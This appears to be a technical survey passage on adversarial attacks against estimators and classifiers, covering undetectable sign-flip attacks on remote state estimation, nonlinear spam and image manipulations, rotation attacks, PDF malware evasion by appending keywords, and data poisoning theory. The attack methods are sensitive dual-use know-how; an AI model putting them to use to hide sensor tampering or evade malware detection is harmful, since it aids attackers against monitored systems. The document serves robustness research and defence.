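Real noise often contains more extreme values than a Gaussian distribution would produce. Mairaj ud din, Bhatti and Ahmed (2026), in *Distribution-Free Budgeted Stealthy Attack Scheduling for Remote State Estimation*, point out that matching the variance is then not enough to hide an attack. If an attacker sends Tz + b with T strictly between −1 and 1, the Gaussian noise b makes extreme values rarer than in genuine innovations. With T = 0, a test for this shortage caught the attack 78 per cent of the time from 200 innovations. When the noise is symmetric, the sign flip (T = −1) is the only attack of the form Tz + b that preserves the distribution of each innovation.

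A flip also leaves the size of every innovation unchanged, so any test that uses only the sizes gives the same result with and without the attack, whatever the noise. With Gaussian noise, no test on the innovations can detect the attack, even if the attacker flips only some of them, provided the choice depends only on their sizes.

Mairaj ud din and colleagues consider an attacker who can alter only a small share of the transmissions and therefore flips the largest innovations. With Gaussian noise, flipping the largest 2 per cent raised the mean squared estimation error to 1.75 times its normal value. With heavy-tailed noise, however, this selective attack leaves a trace in the correlation between successive innovations. An outlier reading produces a large innovation, and the next one tends to have the opposite sign because the filter overreacted to the outlier. More ordinary innovations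 tend slightly to be followed by one of the same sign, so the correlation normally averages out to zero. When only the large innovations are flipped, the two effects no longer cancel.

A whiteness test, which checks whether consecutive innovations are uncorrelated, can detect the change. Mairaj ud din and colleagues set one to raise false alarms 1 per cent of the time and applied it to 5,000 innovations at a time:

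| Noise | Share of innovations flipped | Attacks detected |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy-tailed | Largest 2% | 100% |
| Heavy-tailed | Largest 50% | 11.3% |
| Gaussian | Any share tested | At most 1.8% |

Attacks built from past data are easier to detect. Mairaj ud din, Bhatti and Ahmed (2026) note in *When Stealth Requires Memory* that these attacks leave correlations between time steps, so a whiteness test that looks far enough back can detect them even under Gaussian noise. Adding this test removes much of the advantage that the stronger linear attacks have over the sign flip.

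Tests on innovations can miss other disturbances too. *Optimal Design of Stealthy Attacks in Partially Observed Linear Systems* (2026) analyses disturbances that follow a fixed plan in a continuous-time model. In this setting, the tests always detect a disturbance of the measurements alone but can miss one that acts on the process. The first result does not apply to the sign flip, which depends on the random innovations instead of following a fixed plan.

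Since no test on Gaussian innovations can reveal the flip, the defender has to protect the connection. Zhou lists encryption as one possible measure, but notes that it may be too demanding for devices with little computing power. Sending raw measurements instead of innovations does not prevent the attack. An attacker who knows the system and the remote computer's prediction at the start of the attack can run a Kalman filter on the true measurements to compute each innovation z, and can also track the computer's distorted predictions. The attacker then sends the computer's predicted measurement minus z, and the computer calculates an innovation of −z.

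## Manipulations that no fixed matrix can express

A manipulation is a function f that turns each input x into f(x). It is the same as multiplying by a fixed matrix if it passes two tests:

- Doubling test: doubling the input doubles the output, and the same holds for any other factor, so f(cx) = c·f(x).
- Sum test: the output of a sum is the sum of the outputs, so f(x + x') = f(x) + f(x').

A single counterexample to either test rules out every matrix. For an affine map, run the tests on f(x) − f(0).

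### Clipping, rounding and conditional changes

Suppose an adversary doubles an image's contrast by doubling every pixel value and clipping any result above 1. A pixel of 0.4 becomes 0.8, but a pixel of 0.8 becomes 1 instead of 1.6. No fixed matrix can express this manipulation, because doubling the input to a matrix always doubles the output.

A fixed matrix also cannot express rounding. Suppose a spammer replaces half of the mentions of "free" with "complimentary", rounding down. With one "free" the spammer replaces none, and with two the spammer replaces one, but a matrix that gives zero replacements for one mention must also give zero for two. A matrix that replaces exactly half comes close, since its number of replacements is off by at most ½. With weights of 0.5 and 0.1 for the two words, the score it predicts is off by at most 0.2.

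A spammer might replace "free" with "complimentary" only in emails that contain "meeting". With the counts in the order "free", "complimentary", "meeting", this rule leaves (3, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1) unchanged but turns their sum, (3, 0, 1), into (0, 3, 1). No fixed matrix can do this, because a matrix that leaves two vectors unchanged also leaves their sum unchanged. The rule does pass the doubling test for positive factors, since multiplying all the counts by a positive number multiplies the result by the same number. It fails the sum test because the change to "free" depends on context, as it would if the spammer replaced the word in "free gift" but not in "feel free".

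An extra feature can make linear the rule that replaces "free" with "complimentary" when an email contains "meeting". Let p be the count of "free" if the email contains "meeting", and zero otherwise. The rule then subtracts p from the count of "free", adds p to the count of "complimentary" and sets p to zero, which a 4-by-4 matrix can do. But with a vocabulary of 1,000 words, covering every such rule would require almost a million extra features, one for each ordered pair of words.

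Deleting whichever feature matters most also fails the sum test. If two words have equal positive weights, (3, 1) becomes (0, 1) and (1, 4) becomes (1, 0), and these outputs add up to (1, 1). The sum of the inputs, (4, 5), becomes (4, 0). No fixed matrix can therefore describe the rule for choosing which feature to delete, although a diagonal matrix describes each individual deletion. More generally, a matrix chosen for a particular pair of examples can turn the first into the second, as long as the first is non-zero.

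*Towards Practical Verification of Machine Learning* (2017) considers image filters that replace each pixel by the average, median, minimum or maximum of the square around it. Only the average is linear, so no fixed matrix can express the other three. For three pixels, the medians of (3, 0, 0) and (0, 3, 0) are both 0, but the median of their sum, (3, 3, 0), is 3.

| Manipulation | Doubling test (positive factors) | Sum test |
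|---|---|---|
| Doubling contrast, then clipping | Fails | Fails |
| Replacing half of a word's mentions, rounded down | Fails | Fails |
| Replacing a word only if another is present | Passes | Fails |
| Deleting the most important feature | Passes | Fails |
| Median filter | Passes | Fails |
| Average filter | Passes | Passes |

#### The best matrix for a clipped image

Even if a manipulation fails the tests, a matrix may still approximate it closely on the data that matter. For example, if we double the contrast of four two-pixel images and clip the pixel values at 1, the least-squares matrix for these images is [1.3 0.3; 0.3 1.3].

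| Original | Doubled and clipped | Output of the best matrix |
|---|---|---|
| (0.2, 0.8) | (0.4, 1) | (0.5, 1.1) |
| (0.4, 0.6) | (0.8, 1) | (0.7, 0.9) |
| (0.6, 0.4) | (1, 0.8) | (0.9, 0.7) |
| (0.8, 0.2) | (1, 0.4) | (1.1, 0.5) |

The matrix's output is off by 0.1 at every pixel, so its mean squared error is 0.01. This is a tenth of the mean squared change that the manipulation makes to the pixels, which is 0.1.

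The matrix mixes the two pixels even though clipping treats each one separately. In these images the pixels always add up to 1, so the fit uses their sum as a constant. For a new image, (0.8, 0.8), the matrix gives 1.28 for both pixels, while the true value is 1. The best diagonal matrix multiplies both pixels by 1.5 and has a typical error of 0.16. Some matrix fits the first two images exactly, so a good fit to very few examples is little evidence that a matrix can express clipping.

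### Searching over rotations

Rotating an image by a fixed angle is a matrix multiplication. An adversary who may choose any angle up to 30 degrees has a family of matrices, which is not convex because the average of two members may lie outside it. For example, averaging a rotation to the left and a rotation to the right gives two faint, overlaid copies of the image.

The worst angle of rotation is hard to find, even when the classifier is linear. Shifts along a line of pixels have the same problem and are easier to calculate. Suppose an image has one bright pixel, which the adversary can shift by up to three places, and the weights of the four positions are 1, 0.2, 0.8 and −1. The score falls from 1 to 0.2 after one place, rises to 0.8 after two and falls to −1 after three. A search that moves one place at a time and only accepts lower scores stops at 0.2, where the classifier is still right.

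If the adversary could also use mixtures of shifts, the search could move gradually and directly from the original to the three-place shift, and the score would fall steadily from 1 to −1. For a linear classifier, allowing mixtures does not lower the worst-case score, because a mixture's score is a weighted average of the individual shifts' scores and so is never below the lowest of them. But a neural network may respond to a mixture in ways it would not respond to any single shift.

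Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, rotated images by up to 30 degrees and shifted them by up to about 10 per cent of their size. They compared three ways to find the most harmful combination of rotation and shift. Gradient search took 200 small steps in the direction that raised the loss fastest, random search tried ten combinations, and grid search tried all 775 combinations of 31 angles and 25 shifts. The table shows the accuracy of ordinary networks.

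| Dataset | No attack | Gradient search | Ten random tries | Grid search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.3% | 79.8% | 73.3% | 26.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 92.6% | 62.7% | 20.1% | 2.8% |
| ImageNet | 76.0% | 63.1% | 47.8% | 31.4% |

Gradient search did worse than ten random tries on every dataset, although it usually works well for small additive perturbations. The loss had many low peaks where the search could get stuck, and the angles that fooled a network often formed several separate ranges. An evaluation that relied on gradients would have greatly overestimated the networks' robustness. Training on the worst of ten random transformations and voting over several transformed copies of each test image raised accuracy under grid search to 82 per cent on CIFAR-10, but only 56 per cent on ImageNet.

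Gradient search has the same weakness in aircraft landing systems. Theau and Ducoffe (2026), in *Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation*, tested a system that finds the corners of a runway in a camera image and computes the aircraft's position from them. On 100 images, gradient search over the camera's roll angle was no better than random search, and it was worse when contrast could change too. The most failures (position errors above 1,000 metres) were found by a global search, which repeatedly divides the range of angles and concentrates on the parts that could still contain the worst one. For rolls of up to 15 degrees, ten rounds narrowed the search to less than a fifth of the range. The global search is guaranteed to converge if the error has a limited rate of change, but this assumption fails if the system suddenly picks a different object as the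 runway.

#### Proving safety for a range of angles

Searching over camera angles cannot prove that no harmful angle exists. In *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026) verify networks against camera movements around flat objects such as road signs. As the camera turns, a pixel may change from black to white to grey, so its value is not a linear function of the angle. Letting every pixel vary independently within a large enough interval would cover these changes, but it would also include many images that no camera movement produces, and the resulting bounds are often too loose to prove anything.

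Durand and colleagues bound each pixel's value above and below with straight lines. They fit each line to the pixel's values at sampled angles, use a limit on how fast the value can change to calculate the furthest it could cross the line, and shift the line by that amount. Their bounds were up to 7 per cent tighter than those of an earlier method and took up to 89 per cent less time to compute. Networks from a standard verification benchmark were still vulnerable to changes of perspective. The method assumes a mostly flat scene with nothing blocking the view, but it also works for other scenes if the camera only rotates.

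### Combining shifts with pixel noise

Earlier work had found an input that a linear classifier gets right under a feature swap or a small additive perturbation alone, but not under both together. Rowe, Thérien and colleagues (2022), in *A Closer Look at Robustness to L-infinity and Spatial Perturbations*, prove a much stronger result for a simple model of data. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature equals the label with probability p ≥ ½. The other d − 1 features are weak, and each is normally distributed with mean yη and variance 1, where η ≥ 1/√d.

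The adversary can move the strong feature to any of N = d/8 positions by swapping it with a weak one, and can then change every feature by up to 2η. By the theorem, no linear classifier is right more than half the time under this attack. If η = 3/√d and there is no attack, adding up the weak features gives the right label more than 99 per cent of the time.

The proof works because the added noise is large enough to reverse the average of every weak feature. Suppose the adversary also moves the strong feature to the reachable position with the smallest absolute weight, a. The strong feature then contributes at most a(1 − 2η) to the margin. Each of the other N − 1 reachable positions lowers the margin by at least aη on average, so the average margin is at most

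a(1 − (N + 1)η).

With 784 features (as in an MNIST image), η = 1/28 and N = 98, this is −2.5a. More training data would not help, because the theorem covers every possible set of weights.

The theorem is stated for 24 or more features, but the bound above is negative only when there are about 47 or more. With 24 features, η = 1/√24 and p = 1, equal weights on the three reachable positions give the right answer about 55 per cent of the time, if the original position counts as one of the three. The result still holds for images of realistic size.

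Rowe and colleagues also trained neural networks against different attacks. On CIFAR-10, the attacks could rotate images by up to 30 degrees, shift them by up to three pixels and change each pixel value by about 0.03.

| Attack used in training | Accuracy under pixel noise | Under rotation and shift | Under both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel noise | 53% | 19% | 4% |
| Rotation and shift | 0% | 82% | 0% |
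| The worse of the two for each image | 51% | 77% | 14% |
| Both together | 40% | 68% | 19% |
| A random choice of noise, shift or both | 49% | 76% | 35% |

Training only on the combined attack worked less well than alternating between the three types. The true worst-case accuracy may be even lower than measured, because the combined attack finds the most harmful rotation and shift before adding noise, and another rotation might have done more harm when combined with noise.

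### When the altered file must still work

A matrix can produce feature vectors that no real object has. The malware detector that Biggio and colleagues attacked counts keywords in PDF files. Removing content may break a file, so the attacker can only raise the counts, by appending a new version with extra keywords. Because counts are never negative, a matrix A never lowers a count in any file exactly when A − I has no negative entries. This condition excludes deletion and substitution.

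This restriction barely protected a linear classifier, because adding five to ten keywords was almost always enough to evade it. The attack added the keyword with the most favourable weight until its count reached a limit of 100, then moved to the next. The first keyword was usually "Linearized", which is common in legitimate files. Adding the same ten keywords to every file is an affine map, so a very simple linear model describes this attack well.

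To describe edits that change several features at once, let column k of a matrix B list the effects of edit k, and let u count how often the attacker makes each edit. If the original file has features x, the new file has features x + Bu. B multiplies the edit counts u rather than the features x. The formula accounts for each edit's side effects on other features but does not guarantee that the file will open or that its malicious code will run.

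*Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (2019) states four requirements: the attacker must have a way to make the change, the altered object must keep its function, it must look plausible, and the change must survive preprocessing. *How to Train your Antivirus* (2024) adds that features cannot be mapped back to a program, so even a perfect feature vector does not tell an attacker how to build one. Biggio and colleagues suggest editing the real object at each step of the search and choosing the edit that comes closest to the desired features.

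### Choosing the attack before or after seeing the data

An attack is data-oblivious if the adversary chooses the matrix before seeing any training data. If the original examples are independent draws from one distribution, the manipulated ones are then independent draws from another. A data-aware adversary reads the training data first. For example, it might shrink the direction in which the data matrix varies least. This is a matrix multiplication, but the adversary needs the data to find that direction.

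Deng, Garg and colleagues (2020), in *A Separation Result Between Data-oblivious and Data-aware Poisoning Attacks*, prove that seeing the data can make an attack much stronger. In their setting, the learner uses the Lasso to select the relevant features, and the adversary tries to change that selection by adding k examples of limited size. Data-oblivious and data-aware adversaries both know the learning algorithm and the distribution of the data, but only the data-aware adversary sees the actual sample.

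For any k and any two probabilities ε₁ < ε₂, they construct a problem with normally distributed data in which

- no data-oblivious adversary succeeds with probability above ε₁
- some data-aware adversary succeeds with probability at least ε₂.

The construction uses a very large number of irrelevant features. Each has a small chance of accidentally correlating with the labels strongly enough that k extra examples can get it selected. With enough features, at least one is likely to be vulnerable, but nobody can tell which without seeing the sample. A data-oblivious adversary has to guess which one to attack, because the size limit prevents it from attacking them all at once.

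Deng and colleagues tested this with 300 examples and 500,000 features of random noise. Their attack added copies of an example with a 1 in the chosen feature, zeros elsewhere and the label 1. Adversaries who saw more of the data needed fewer copies on average. In two datasets of gene measurements, adversaries who saw half of the data still could not identify the most vulnerable feature. On MNIST, which is less noisy, seeing a much smaller share of the data helped.

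They also compare the two adversaries in classification. If the adversary adds a fraction ε of poisoned examples, a data-aware attack can raise the error rate by an amount proportional to ε, while any data-oblivious attack raises it on average by at most a constant multiple of ε². This comparison gives less evidence about the value of seeing the sample, because the data-oblivious adversary also does not know the true boundary between the classes, which a public description of the task could reveal.

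#### Does keeping the data secret help?

Deng and colleagues suggest that their result gives organisations a security reason to keep training data private. Blanc and Valiant (2024) prove in *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent* that a learner can get much of the same protection by collecting more data. If a learner that uses n examples withstands a data-oblivious adversary, it can also withstand the corresponding data-aware one by collecting a larger sample and training on n examples drawn from it at random. The adversary must alter the large sample without knowing which examples the learner will use.

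The two results are compatible because Deng and colleagues keep the learner and the sample size fixed. The larger sample in Blanc and Valiant's proof is on the order of n⁴, multiplied by factors for the desired accuracy and the number of changes the adversary can make to an example. For n = 300, n⁴ is 8.1 billion. The learner may need far fewer examples in practice, but Blanc and Valiant also prove that some increase is unavoidable. In one problem, the learner estimates how many of m possible values a uniform distribution can take. Roughly √m examples are enough when a data-oblivious adversary removes some of them, but roughly m are needed when the adversary is data-aware.

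*On the Learnability of Distribution Classes with Adaptive Adversaries* (2025) proves that some classes of distributions are learnable when a data-oblivious adversary adds examples, but that no amount of data is enough to learn them when the adversary is data-aware.

### Exact worst cases without matrices

Analysts who do not want to assume linearity usually put a bounded set around each example, or let the adversary replace up to k examples with anything. Sosnin and colleagues write both limits as constraints for an optimization program. For each training example i, a variable sᵢ equals 1 if the adversary alters the example and 0 otherwise, and these variables sum to at most k. In the bounded version, each feature of example i may move by at most δsᵢ, which is zero for unaltered examples. In the replacement version, an altered example may lie anywhere in a box large enough to contain all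 plausible data.

The program also includes every training step as an equation. These equations are quadratic because they multiply unknown weights by unknown data. The hinge loss requires another yes-or-no variable each time the learner uses an example, so four passes over 80 examples add 320 such variables. The solver searches for stronger attacks while lowering a proven upper limit on the damage. When the damage from the strongest attack found equals that limit, the solver has found the exact worst case.

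Every model that Sosnin and colleagues tested had a single linear layer, and each run had a limit of one hour.

| Dataset | Training examples | Features | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iris flowers | 80 | 4 | Replace up to 8 examples |
| Artificial half-moons | 100 | 9 | Flip labels |
| Diabetes | 320 | 10 | Change up to 50 labels by up to 0.5 |

On the half-moons data, the solver proved the exact worst case only for up to five flipped labels, which can be chosen from 100 in about 75 million ways. For six or more flips, it gave a valid upper limit on the damage. The optimal attack on the diabetes data made the training loss oscillate instead of settling. Earlier methods that compute only an upper limit could not guarantee any accuracy above zero in these experiments.

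These sets do not describe a shared matrix well. Doubling the count of a common word changes almost every email, so a guarantee for eight altered emails does not cover it. Setting k to the full number of examples would cover it, but would also let every email change independently, making the adversary much stronger. In principle, the program could require each altered example to equal Axᵢ, with the entries of A as unknowns, but Sosnin and colleagues did not test this.

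### The case for using matrices anyway

Matrices make many worst cases easy to compute. For a fixed linear classifier, the worst case under deletion, or under independent limits on matrix entries, can be computed for thousands of features, whereas exact certification against poisoning has so far handled about ten features.

Matrix attacks are also easy to read. If the column for "free" has its only 1 in the row for "complimentary", an analyst can see that the spammer replaces "free" with "complimentary" and ask whether a real spammer could do that. A list of thousands of separately altered emails does not give the substitution rule.

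If the adversary can carry out a matrix manipulation, the damage it causes is a lower bound on the damage that adversary can do. For example, a spammer who can choose whether to replace each "free" with "complimentary" can push an email's score at least as low as replacing all of them would. In the sensor problem where flipping every sign is the worst attack, the lower bound equals the true worst case, even among non-linear attacks. Exact solvers can also use such bounds, since they can start from any permitted attack. A shared matrix that affects only a rare word may change few enough examples to be permitted.

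Separate deletions can do more damage than shared ones, so the worst case over shared matrices is not an upper bound on the damage from separate deletions.
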